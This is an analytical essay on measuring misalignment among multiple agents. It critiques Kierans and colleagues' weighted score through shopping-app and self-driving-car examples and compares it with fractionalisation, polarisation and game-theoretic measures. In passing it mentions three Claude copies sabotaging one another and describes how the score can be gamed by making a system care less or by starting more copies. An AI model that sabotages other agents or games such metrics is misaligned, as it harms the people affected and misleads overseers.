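Some of these changes are older than they appear in the table. Kierans and colleagues list graded conflict and importance among their extensions of the contention model, but Jang and colleagues had already written conflict as a probability that could take any value, and set it to 1 only for mutually exclusive stances. They had also multiplied contention by importance. Kierans and colleagues were new in letting importance differ from one agent to the next, so that the same disagreement could count for more between two agents who both cared about it.

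The two measures are closest when all goals are mutually exclusive and all weights are 1. Kierans and colleagues give a separate formula for mutually exclusive goals. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers of agents holding each goal, the score for an area is

2 × (a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ + …) / (n(n − 1))

In the town with ten residents, the five supporters and three opponents give a misalignment of 2 × 15 / 90, or 0.33. The figure was 0.30 before normalisation, and it is higher now only because the first slip stays out of the hat when the second is drawn.

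The published formula sums only over actual goals and leaves out the null goal. This is correct if the null goal conflicts with nothing. Including it by mistake would count the two residents without an opinion as in conflict with all eight others. The score would rise to 0.69, and most of the supposed conflict would involve people who had no view on the street.

Without normalisation, a large population that splits evenly between mutually exclusive goals, with all weights at 1, scores close to 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. Kierans and colleagues describe scores near (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of goals, as high misalignment. They also treat this value as a limit that evenly divided populations stay below, but small populations can exceed it. For example, two agents with opposed goals score 1, because the only pair is in conflict.

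### The shopping app, worked through

For the shopping example, Kierans and colleagues reduce each agent's aims to one goal per area and assign the following weights:

| Agent | Groceries | Weight | Household items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Convenience at a low price | 0.8 | No impulse buying | 0.6 |
| Shop | Higher net profits | 0.9 | Clearing stock | 0.7 |
| Recommender | Largest total at checkout | 1.0 | Largest total at checkout | 1.0 |

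For groceries, they set every conflict value at 0.1. For household items, the value is 0.5 between the parent and the shop, 0.9 between the parent and the recommender, and 0.3 between the shop and the recommender. The recommender's goal is the same in both areas, but it conflicts more with the parent's goal for household items because the parent wants something different there.

Take the parent and the shop on household items. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.42, and the square root of 0.42 is about 0.648. Multiplying this by their conflict value of 0.5 gives 0.324. The other pairs work in the same way:

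| Pair | Groceries | Household items |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and shop | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Parent and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, the average of the scores for the two areas. The parent and the recommender account for more than half of the total for household items. The shop and its own recommender contribute 0.251, which reflects the problem with returned goods.

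The printed formula divides the sum by n(n − 1), the number of ordered pairs, which counts "parent and shop" and "shop and parent" separately. For three agents, this is 6. The published table of conflict values lists each pair only once, so adding up the three pairs' contributions and dividing by 6 would give 0.21 for household items, half the correct score. Counting each pair twice and dividing by 6 gives the correct score, as does counting each pair once and dividing by 3, as above.

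Kierans and colleagues observe that the results fit the intuition that the three agents are much better aligned on groceries than on household items. This was almost bound to happen, because they had assigned higher conflict values to household items. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them in a real shop, so the example shows how the score works but not how misaligned shopping apps are. The calculation adds to the intuition a way to keep track of several pairs at once and see which contributes most.

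The score also depends on how many agents of each kind are in the population, because all agents are equally likely to be drawn. If a second parent with the same goals and weights starts using the app, there are six pairs to average. The two parents agree perfectly, so the score for household items falls from 0.42 to 0.38, although the recommender treats each of them exactly as before.

### Why the weighted score is not a probability

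Kierans and colleagues write the misalignment score as a probability. This is correct if all the weights are 1 and the conflict values are themselves probabilities. The average over all pairs is then the probability that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals. The score is still a probability after averaging over problem areas, with the area drawn at random too.

For household items, the three conflict values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 average about 0.57, which is the probability that two randomly drawn agents have incompatible goals. The published score is lower, at 0.42, because the weights reduce each pair's contribution according to how much the agents care, not whether their goals are compatible.

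If the parent's weight on household items rose from 0.6 to the maximum of 1, the score would rise from 0.42 to 0.52, even though the goals and conflict values stayed the same. If nobody cared about household items at all, the score would be 0, even with mutually exclusive goals. Kierans and colleagues interpret a score of 0 as perfect alignment, in which all agents have identical or fully compatible goals, but with weights in the formula, it can also mean that the agents don't care about the issue.

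The square root in the geometric mean keeps the combined weight on the same scale as the individual ones, so two agents with weights of 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.6 and not 0.36. This is sensible for a measure of how much a pair cares, but the combined weight doesn't correspond to the chance of any event in the model, even if each weight is treated as the chance that an agent acts on its goal. If the agents decide independently, the chance that both act is the product of their weights. For the parent and the shop on household items, that product is 0.42, whereas the geometric mean is about 0.65.

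The weighted score is better understood as the average strength of conflict between pairs, which depends on both incompatibility and importance. The unweighted average of 0.57 is the better measure of how often two agents have incompatible goals. Someone deciding which area the shop should fix first may prefer the weighted scores, because a clash over something neither side cares about is less urgent.

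## What moves the score, and does it measure the right thing?

The misalignment score depends on the list of problem areas, the goals in each area, the number of agents holding each goal, the conflict values and the importance weights. Kierans and colleagues ran five computer simulations to see how changing these affects the score. The simulations used abstract "worlds" in which goals have numbers instead of content and every agent has one goal in each area.

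### Five simulations

In the first four simulations, all goals within an area were mutually exclusive, and every weight was 1 except the one that the third simulation varied.

| What changed | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of areas | 1 to 5 areas with 3 goals each, goals assigned at random, up to 100 agents | The score settles near 0.67, however many areas there are |
| Number of goals | 4 areas with 2 to 5 goals each, goals assigned at random, up to 100 agents | The score settles near 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 |
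| Weight of one goal | 1 to 4 areas with 2 or 4 goals each; the weight of one goal in one area runs from 0 to 1 | The score rises with the weight, but less when there are more areas |
| Distribution of goals | 1,000 agents, 1 area with 2 to 5 goals; the share holding the first goal runs from 0 to 1 | The score peaks when all camps are the same size |
| Conflict values | 120 agents, 1 to 3 areas with up to 10 goals each, random weights from 0.25 to 0.75 | The score rises with the number of goals and the average conflict value |

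In the first simulation, scores varied a lot in small groups and settled as the groups grew. Kierans and colleagues infer that overall misalignment becomes more predictable in larger populations, but this follows from how they assigned the goals. If each agent gets one of three goals at random, any two agents have a two-in-three chance of disagreeing, whatever the group's size. A larger group contains more pairs, so random variation averages out. Real agents don't choose independently, because people copy their friends and thousands of AI agents may run on the same model. Even a large population can therefore swing from one side to the other.

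The third simulation involved 1,000 agents according to the text and 100 according to the graph's caption, but this makes little difference to the result. Kierans and colleagues write that reducing one goal group's weight to zero in an area effectively eliminates misalignment there. This is true if the area has only two goals, because every conflict then involves the group that no longer cares. With four equal groups, only three of the six pairings involve the indifferent group. The other three groups still disagree, so the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.375. Kierans and colleagues do observe that the score starts higher with four goals.

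The score is also more sensitive to changes in small weights than in large ones, because the formula takes a square root. With two equal camps, the score is 0.5 × √w, where w is the weight of the camp that varies. Cutting w from 1 to 0.25 halves the score, and cutting it from 0.25 to 0 removes the other half. Mistaking a weight of 0.05 for 0.15 therefore causes a larger error in the score than mistaking 0.85 for 0.95.

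In the fourth simulation, extra goals add little to the score when most agents agree. If 90% of the population holds one goal, the score is 0.18 when the rest all hold a second goal and 0.19 when they are spread over four others. If only half the population holds the first goal, the scores are 0.50 and 0.69. When nobody holds the first goal, the score equals the peak for a world with one fewer goal.

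In the fifth simulation, all pairs of goals within an area had the same conflict value. Three areas with values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 scored about the same as one area with a value of 0.50. Kierans and colleagues see this as a strength because the score captures the combined effect of several conflicts. However, one severe and one mild conflict can produce about the same total as two moderate ones. Neighbours who fight bitterly over a boundary but otherwise get along may need a different response from neighbours with several small irritations.

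All five results follow from the formula, so the simulations check that the program works and illustrate the formula's behaviour. They can't show whether a high score is associated with bad outcomes, such as sabotage or unwanted purchases. Kierans and colleagues suggest applying the model to existing simulations of interacting agents, such as DeepMind's Concordia. That would be a better test, because researchers could compare the score with what the agents then do.

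### Small groups can exceed the supposed ceiling

As an evenly divided population grows, its score approaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of mutually exclusive goals. Kierans and colleagues treat this value as an upper bound, but the score approaches it from above. For *n* agents in equal camps, all with weights of 1, the score is

(k − 1)/k × n/(n − 1)

The second fraction is always greater than 1. With two camps, the score is 1 for two agents, 0.67 for four, 0.56 for ten and 0.5005 for a thousand. The score is higher in small groups because the two agents drawn must be different, which rules out pairing an agent with itself. Such a pair could never be in conflict, and excluding it has more effect when each agent makes up a noticeable share of its own camp.

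(*k* − 1)/*k* is a true maximum for contention because Dori-Hacohen and colleagues allow the same person to be drawn twice. The 2024 preprint of the misalignment paper still divided by n², as they did, so no population's score could exceed the bound there either.

Group size has a negligible effect on the score for a country but not for a household. A family of four that splits two against two scores 0.67, while an equally divided nation scores 0.50. Multiplying each score by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of members in the group, removes this effect and gives 0.50 for both.

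### A car meets a pedestrian

The second case study in the published paper uses CARLA (Car Learning to Act), a simulator for testing self-driving software. In one of its scenarios, an unexpected obstacle appears in the road and the car must brake or swerve. Kierans and colleagues suppose that the obstacle is a pedestrian.

Kierans and colleagues take the car's weights from CARLA's public leaderboard, which multiplies a car's score by a coefficient each time it commits an infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists coefficients of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A lower coefficient means a harsher penalty, so the researchers subtract it from 1 to get the weight. They estimate the pedestrian's weights themselves.

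Both agents want to avoid all eight events, but Kierans and colleagues assume the agents may clash over how to avoid them, and try conflict values of 0.5 and 1. The last column below is calculated from their inputs, for one car and one pedestrian with a conflict value of 1.

| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
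| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.21 |

The two agents are in complete conflict about everything, including how to avoid a collision that could kill one of them, but their overall score is only 0.21. The pedestrian barely cares about seven of the eight events, and each of those counts as much in the average as the collision.

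Kierans and colleagues ran this case with 1,000 agents and varied the share that were cars. In their model, cars don't conflict with each other, and neither do pedestrians. In an evenly mixed population, only about half of all pairs are a car and a pedestrian, which brings the score down to about 0.11. They note that the many low-weight areas keep the score low across almost the whole range, and confirm this by setting every weight to 1, which raises the peak to about 0.5.

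In the 2024 preprint, Kierans and colleagues instead gave the two agents the same goals, left the conflict value out of the calculation, and took the ordinary average of the weights. They got 0.70 for pedestrian collisions and 0.254 overall. But by their definition, identical goals have a conflict value of 0, so both scores should have been 0. The published version avoids this by assuming a conflict, but that assumption now determines the result. If the car and the pedestrian agree on how to avoid a collision, the score is 0 again, and the case study doesn't show which conflict value is right.

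A more serious problem is that the score can show better alignment between a pedestrian and a car when the car gives no weight to hitting pedestrians. Suppose the developers set that weight to 0 and change nothing else. The misalignment score for pedestrian collisions falls from 0.70 to 0, and the overall score falls from 0.21 to 0.12.

This happens because the model treats an agent with a weight of 0 as having no goal, and therefore no conflict with anyone. That works for opinions about a street closure, but badly when one agent's safety depends on another agent's care. An analyst could avoid the problem by giving the indifferent car a different goal, such as arriving quickly, and marking it as conflicting with the pedestrian's. But the analyst would have to recognise the danger first, so the score would add little.

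In the preprint, Kierans and colleagues discuss a milder version of this, in which the car could lower its misalignment with the pedestrian by caring less about hitting other vehicles, which would endanger everyone else on the road. They don't consider this a failure of the model, since the pedestrian does care less about those collisions. Their remedy is to include many stakeholders and scenarios, which they compare to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Adding passengers and other drivers would help with vehicle collisions, but it wouldn't help with the car that ignores pedestrians, because that car conflicts less with the pedestrian it endangers. They also propose the model as a potential optimisation function, so a developer who trained a system to minimise the score could succeed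 by making the system care less.

The score also depends on how the weights are scaled. CARLA's organisers later changed the penalty formula because entrants could protect their scores by stopping the car early, when driving on risked larger penalties than staying still. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the coefficients for all infractions), and hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0. A first collision with a pedestrian therefore still halves the score. Using the new coefficients directly as weights would give 0.28 for the car and the pedestrian. Using the share of the score lost through a single infraction, as the original weights did, would still give 0.21. The organisers chose the coefficients to rank driving software, and neither method shows how much a car "cares" about anything.

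### Adding and splitting problem areas

In the shopping example, the overall score of 0.26 was the average of 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household items. If an analyst adds a third area with no conflict, such as keeping customers' card details safe, the overall score drops to 0.17, even though the parent still ends up with unwanted ornaments.

Splitting an area also changes the score, even though the agents and their purchases stay the same. If the analyst divides household items into decorations and kitchenware, with the same goals, weights and conflict values in both, the score rises to 0.31. An analyst who wanted to make the shop look less misaligned could instead split groceries into ten kinds of food, which would lower the score to 0.12.

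Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of areas would stop areas that agents barely care about from diluting serious ones. But it would also remove most of the effect that importance is supposed to have on the score. In the case of the car and the pedestrian, the score would be 1, the conflict value, however little either of them cared.

Problem areas can also overlap. Kierans and colleagues give the example of the stop sign rule, which overlaps with obeying the law, reducing the risk of a collision and behaving predictably. Rolling slowly through a stop sign breaks the law, but other drivers may expect it, while speeding through one is illegal, unpredictable and dangerous. It is unclear whether an analyst should count this as one area, three or four. They also compare choosing what to include to the frame problem in AI, the problem of stating which facts matter when something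 changes without listing all the irrelevant ones. They suggest including only conditions that affect the agents' goals, but acknowledge that predicting which conditions those are is just as hard.

Critch and Krueger asked where to draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned", and Kierans and colleagues cite this question as one reason to measure misalignment. The score can't be used to set a general threshold, because an overall score of 0.2 may reflect a minor conflict in every area or a serious conflict in one area alongside many harmless ones. Comparing scores makes more sense when the list of areas is fixed in advance, for example when a shop calculates the score before and after changing its recommender.

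### Ten copies of the recommender

AI agents are much easier to copy than people. Kierans and colleagues say it is easy to add more agents of each kind to the shopping example and recalculate. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of the recommender. Each copy has the same goals and weights as the original, and the copies don't conflict with one another.

The score for household items then falls from 0.42 to 0.15, because 45 of the 66 pairs among the 12 agents now consist of two recommenders in perfect agreement. With a hundred copies, the score is 0.02.

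Meanwhile, the parent's situation gets worse. The parent's average conflict with the shop and recommenders rises from 0.51 with one recommender to 0.66 with ten, because more agents now push clearance stock. These figures, like those for adding and splitting areas, were calculated from the inputs that Kierans and colleagues published.

The owner of a system can lower a population's misalignment score by starting more copies, even if none of them treats people any better. The lower score could be defended because a randomly chosen pair really is less likely to be in conflict. An analyst could instead count all the copies as one agent, much as Kierans and colleagues do with the shop's employees. This works if the copies act as a unit, but less well if they serve different users or have different instructions, like the three copies of Claude that sabotaged one another over a programming language.

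### Many small camps or two large ones

Researchers in other fields have long used almost the same formula. Österreicher and Casquilho, in *On the Gini–Simpson Index and Its Generalisation*, describe how researchers in different fields reinvented one index several times. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two random draws from a population come from different groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the population, it equals

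1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Economists and political scientists call it fractionalisation when the groups are ethnic or linguistic. For a large population with mutually exclusive goals and full weights, fractionalisation is the same as the misalignment score.

Ecologists also have a version for groups that differ by degrees, called Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the average dissimilarity between two random draws from a community. They calculate it by multiplying the shares of each pair of species by a number for how different the two species are, then adding up the results. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) shows that the index reduces to Gini–Simpson if all differences count as 1. The linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed the same kind of measure in 1956 for the diversity of languages in a country, using the distances between languages.

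The arithmetic behind the misalignment score is older than AI alignment research. If conflict values replace dissimilarities, Rao's index becomes the misalignment score at full weights, apart from the small correction for drawing two different agents. Importance weights can be included by treating agents as the same "species" only if they share both a goal and a weight, and using c × √(w₁w₂) as the dissimilarity.

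The connection is useful because researchers already know how these indices behave. Esteban and Mayoral note in *Social divisions and Conflict* that splitting any group in two raises fractionalisation. If half a town supports closing a street and the other half opposes it, the score is 0.50. If the opponents then split into five equal factions, each with its own incompatible plan, the score rises to 0.70. There are now more disagreements, but the supporters face five small factions instead of one large opposition.

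Measures of polarisation treat this differently. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray start from the idea that hostility between people depends on two things, identification with one's own group and alienation from others. Their measure adds up, over all ordered pairs of groups,

pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, and α is a number above 0 and up to about 1.6. If α were 0, this would be Rao's index again. The extra factor gives more influence to large groups, whose members have many others to identify with.

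A shortcut for cases without data on distances comes from Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*. They set α to 1 and every distance between different groups to 1, and multiply by four so that the index runs from 0 to 1:

4 × [p₁²(1 − p₁) + p₂²(1 − p₂) + …]

The sum in the brackets is proportional to the probability that exactly two of three people drawn at random belong to the same group, so that two allies face an opponent.

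The following table compares the measures in a large population where everyone has a stance, all stances are mutually exclusive and all weights are 1.

| Population | Contention | Misalignment score, or fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, 90% and 10% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Two equal camps | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three equal camps | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten equal camps | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

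With two camps, polarisation and contention are identical. With ten equal camps, contention stays at its maximum, the misalignment score is close to 1 and polarisation is low. In the town whose opponents split into five factions, polarisation would fall from 1 to 0.68 while the misalignment score rose.

Misalignment can fall while polarisation rises. Suppose four equally large fleets of delivery robots share a path and prefer speeds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h. If the conflict value is the difference in speed divided by 30, the misalignment score is 0.42. Esteban and Ray's polarisation measure, with α set to 1 and the result multiplied by four, is also 0.42. If the two slower fleets then settle on 15 km/h and the two faster ones on 35, the misalignment score falls to 0.33 because the average difference in preferred speed has shrunk, but polarisation rises to 0.67 because the robots now form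 two large blocs.

### Which index goes with conflict?

Research on civil wars offers evidence about which kind of index correlates with fighting. Earlier studies had found little or no connection between fractionalisation and civil wars, but Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that ethnic polarisation helped explain their incidence. They cite the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who argued that violence is less common in both very uniform and very diverse societies than in those where a large minority faces a majority. Other researchers have disputed Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's statistical result.

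Later work suggests that the right index depends on what the groups are fighting over. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) distinguishes between private prizes, such as oil revenue, which the winners divide among themselves, and public ones, such as control over policy, which affect everyone. In its model, if members of each group work together, fractionalisation matters more when the prize is private and polarisation matters more when it is public. If they don't work together, a third index, named after Greenberg and Gini, matters more. This third index has the same form as Rao's index, and so as the misalignment score at full weights.

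Esteban and colleagues tested the model on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, divided into five-year periods. In their main analysis, a country had a conflict if at least 25 people died in battle in any year of the period. More polarised and more fractionalised countries had more conflict, and the evidence was somewhat stronger for polarisation. With those two measures held constant, the Greenberg–Gini index, divided by population, was negatively associated with conflict, so the result doesn't mean that countries with more disagreement are more peaceful overall. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that groups in open conflict are very cohesive.

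None of this evidence concerns AI agents, and battle deaths are an extreme outcome, but it is a reason to ask what is at stake before choosing a measure. When agents compete for something divisible, such as server time, many small rivals may cause as much trouble as two large ones. If a forum can have only one moderation policy, two large blocs of users may be harder to deal with than ten small groups. Esteban and Mayoral recommend working out how divisions lead to conflict and deriving the index from that, instead of taking one "off the shelf". Kierans and colleagues chose theirs because it extended the model of contention, and they don't offer a theory of how misalignment leads to harm.

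### What the model leaves out

In an appendix, Kierans and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. It is static, so goals and weights don't change. It is symmetric, so each agent in a pair conflicts with the other to the same degree. It also leaves out power relations, and synergies in which agents achieve more together than separately. Some of these limits have workarounds, such as splitting problem areas into narrower ones and repeating the calculation at different times.

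Splitting an area helps when an agent has more than one aim in it. The parent wants to avoid wasting money and filling the house with junk before a move, and these could be separate areas. But splitting an area changes the score even if nothing else changes. An analyst can prevent this by giving the new areas a combined share equal to that of the old one. Decorations and kitchenware would then each count half as much as groceries, and the overall score would stay at 0.26.

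Repeated snapshots can show that goals or weights have changed, but a lower score may not mean that alignment has really improved. Suppose the parent's weight on avoiding impulse purchases is 0.6 during the day but falls to 0.2 late at night. The score for household items would then drop from 0.42 to 0.28 just as the parent began to buy unwanted ornaments. This would look like an improvement, but the weight might have fallen because the app's persistent recommendations wore the parent down. An analyst could use the parent's daytime weights throughout, but would need a reason to think that they reflect what the parent really wants.

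The preprint's case study of an online forum shows why symmetry can be a problem. An American and an Italian use the forum, which has an AI moderator. They have similar views on immigration but opposite views on gun control, and both want to take part fully. The moderator's training data come mostly from the United States, so it is more likely to mistake ordinary Italian opinions on guns for extreme ones and block them. The moderator can silence the Italian user, who has no such power over the moderator. Yet the model gives the pair a single conflict value, which would be the same if their roles were reversed.

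The score leaves out synergies, so it counts the downsides of contact but none of the benefits. A conflict value can't go below 0, even for agents that help each other. The parent and the shop have a value of 0.1 for groceries, although the parent saves time and the shop makes money. A parent and a shop that never deal with each other would score 0 and appear better aligned. Measures based on incentives can count such gains, because they compare how well each agent does under different arrangements.

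The model also leaves out what agents know. Of LaCroix's three axes of misalignment, it mainly covers objectives, and the choice of population partly covers whose interests count. If the shop told its customers that the recommender maximises the total at checkout, some might ignore its suggestions and buy less. The score would stay the same unless the information also changed someone's goals or weights.

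### Scores by agent and by area

Ecologists face a similar problem with Rao's index. As *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) notes, the index describes a whole community and not what each species contributes, so ecologists use separate measures for individual species. One could likewise calculate a misalignment score for each agent, as its average conflict with all the others. The population's score is the average of these scores. The inputs that Kierans and colleagues published for the shopping example give the following results.

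| | Groceries | Household items | Household items, with ten recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Shop | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Each recommender | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Population | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The last column shows that the population's score fell mainly because the recommenders agree with one another, while the parent's score rose. Because each area has its own column, adding a harmless area can't hide the conflict over household items.

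Separate scores are especially useful for small minorities. If one pedestrian shares a city with 999 cars and the conflict value is 1, the population's score is about 0.0004. The pedestrian's own score is 0.21, the same as when there was only one car. Scoring each area separately as well gives 0.70 for pedestrian collisions.

But separate scores don't solve the problem of indifference. If all 999 cars stopped caring about hitting pedestrians, the pedestrian's score would still improve, from 0.21 to 0.12. To reveal this, an analyst would have to publish the conflict values and each side's weights with the scores. Readers could then see that the cars' weight on hitting pedestrians had fallen to 0 while the pedestrian's was still 0.99.

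## Can misalignment be measured from incentives instead of stated goals?

A car that gives no weight to hitting pedestrians is scored as less misaligned with them, because the score counts conflict only over things both sides care about. Game theorists have measures based on payoffs instead. A payoff is a number for how well an agent does under a given combination of everyone's actions, so it includes the effects of other agents' choices, whether or not those agents care about those effects.

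A small game can show how most of these measures work. Two AI agents, A and B, share a server, and each can either clear up its temporary files or leave them. Each agent starts with 1 point. If an agent clears up its files, it loses 1 point and the other agent gains 2.

| | B clears up | B leaves the files |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears up** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A leaves the files** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

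A's payoff comes first in each cell. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which clearing up is cooperating and leaving the files is defecting. Each agent gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. Social welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both agents to defect, which gives a welfare of 2, while cooperating would give 4.

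### The price of anarchy

In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed dividing the best possible welfare by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, a ratio called the price of anarchy. In the server game it is 4/2, or 2, so the agents lose half the available welfare when each pursues its own interest. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and is also 2 here because the game has only one equilibrium.

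The ratio makes sense only if welfare is positive, an assumption the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* points out. It also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If both agents receive 10 extra points whatever they do, the price of anarchy falls to 24/22, or 1.09. If both lose 0.9 points whatever they do, it rises to 2.2/0.2, or 11. Neither change alters the choice the agents face. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, avoids the problem by comparing how much agents save instead of their total costs, so a common offset cancels out.

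### How much must agents care about each other?

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a share α of social welfare to every agent's payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium.

If both agents cooperate, each gets 2 + 4α. An agent that defects alone gets 3 + 3α, because welfare drops to 3. Cooperation is therefore stable when

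2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α

which means that α must be at least 1. The selfishness level is 1. In general, it depends on what an agent gains by deviating, divided by what the group loses. Here both are 1 point. Adding the same number to all payoffs leaves it unchanged.

The extra welfare in Apt and Schäfer's measure needs a source, unless it exists only in the agents' motives. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead has the agents share the rewards they already earn. Each agent keeps a proportion *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

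If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3*s* by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3(1 − *s*) by cooperating, from its share of B's reward, and 1 by defecting. A does better by cooperating in both cases when *s* is below 2/3, and the agents are indifferent at exactly 2/3, so the self-interest level is 2/3. A higher level is better because the agents need to share less of their rewards.

The two results describe the same degree of concern for others, since an agent with α at 1 or *s* at 2/3 gives its own points twice the weight of the other agent's. The measures set different standards, though, because Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level requires only that no agent prefer to defect when everyone else is cooperating. Suppose mutual cooperation gave each agent 4 points and the other payoffs stayed the same. Neither agent would then want to defect on a cooperating partner, so the selfishness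 level would be 0. But an agent that expected its partner to defect would still defect, so the self-interest level would remain 2/3.

Willis and colleagues also let agents choose whom to share with. For example, three agents might form a ring in which each can give up 1 point to give the next agent 2. They can keep only half of their rewards if they share equally with everyone, but two thirds if each shares only with the agent that can help it. Either way, they need rewards that they can transfer and value equally, and a binding agreement to hand them over.

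### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

Any two-player game is the sum of a game in which the players' interests are identical and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses this split to work out fair settlements. If the first player's payoff in an outcome is *a* and the second player's is *b*, the common-interest part gives each player (a + b)/2. The zero-sum part gives the first player (a − b)/2 and the second player (b − a)/2.

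| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that switches to defecting loses 0.5 points in the common-interest part and gains 1.5 in the zero-sum part, so defection is tempting because it gains the agent 1 point overall.

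Kalai and Kalai calculate a settlement by taking the best outcome of the common-interest part and adding the value of the zero-sum part, which is what each player can guarantee itself there. In the server game, this gives each agent 2, with no payment between them. In another of their examples, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the settlement, the first player does this and the second pays it $2, which leaves both with $1.

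Comparing how much each part of Kalai and Kalai's split varies between outcomes gives a misalignment score, although they don't offer the split as one. In the server game, the squared differences from the average add up to 0.5 for the common-interest part and 4.5 for the zero-sum part, so the zero-sum part accounts for 90% of the variation. This score treats all four outcomes as equally important, including any that the agents would never choose.

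Their settlement applies only to two players, because the value of a zero-sum game has no standard equivalent for larger groups. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the settlement to more players and to games with many steps.

### Conflict without waste, and waste without conflict

Now suppose the two agents must each choose a file format. If both choose the newer format, each gets 2 points. If both choose the older one, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Their interests are identical, but agreeing on either format is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent uses the older format, the other does best to use it too.

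A third game works the opposite way. The agents divide 4 hours of server time, and each can choose to grab extra time. If both grab or neither does, they get 2 hours each. If only one grabs, it gets 3 hours and the other gets 1. Both will grab, but the total is always 4 hours.

| Measure | Clearing up (prisoner's dilemma) | Choosing a format (coordination) | Dividing server time (pure competition) |
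|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Price of stability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Selfishness level | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interest level | 2/3 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Zero-sum share of variation | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The price of anarchy measures how much welfare the agents could lose, whatever the cause. It is 2 in both of the first two games, so it can't distinguish conflict from coordination failure. The selfishness level separates these two games, but it is also 0 in the third, where the agents' interests are completely opposed. Apt and Schäfer note that it is 0 in every game with a constant total and a Nash equilibrium. If such a game has no Nash equilibrium, the selfishness level is infinite.

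Only the zero-sum share ranks the three games in the order most people would expect from a measure of conflict. However, it doesn't show that agents who agree completely may get stuck with the older format. Detecting both problems requires at least two numbers, such as the zero-sum share and the price of anarchy.

Sharing rewards doesn't help with the format either, because both agents always receive the same amount. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma and attribute the failure to an inability to coordinate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which studies AI agents that act for principals, similarly separates the agents' capabilities from their alignment.

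The figure of 2 for the coordination game assumes that agents don't choose at random. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses the newer format with probability 1/3, so they often fail to match and expected welfare is only 4/3. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that the price of anarchy uses expected welfare when an equilibrium involves chance. Including the third equilibrium therefore raises the ratio to 3.

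Another approach is to score what an agent does. The accepted answer in the LessWrong forum thread *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* compares B's effect on A with the best and worst that B could have done for A. When both agents leave their files on the server, B has done the worst it could for A and scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both use the older format, B has done the best it could given A's choice and scores 1. The score separates the two failures, but it doesn't measure the temptation B faced.

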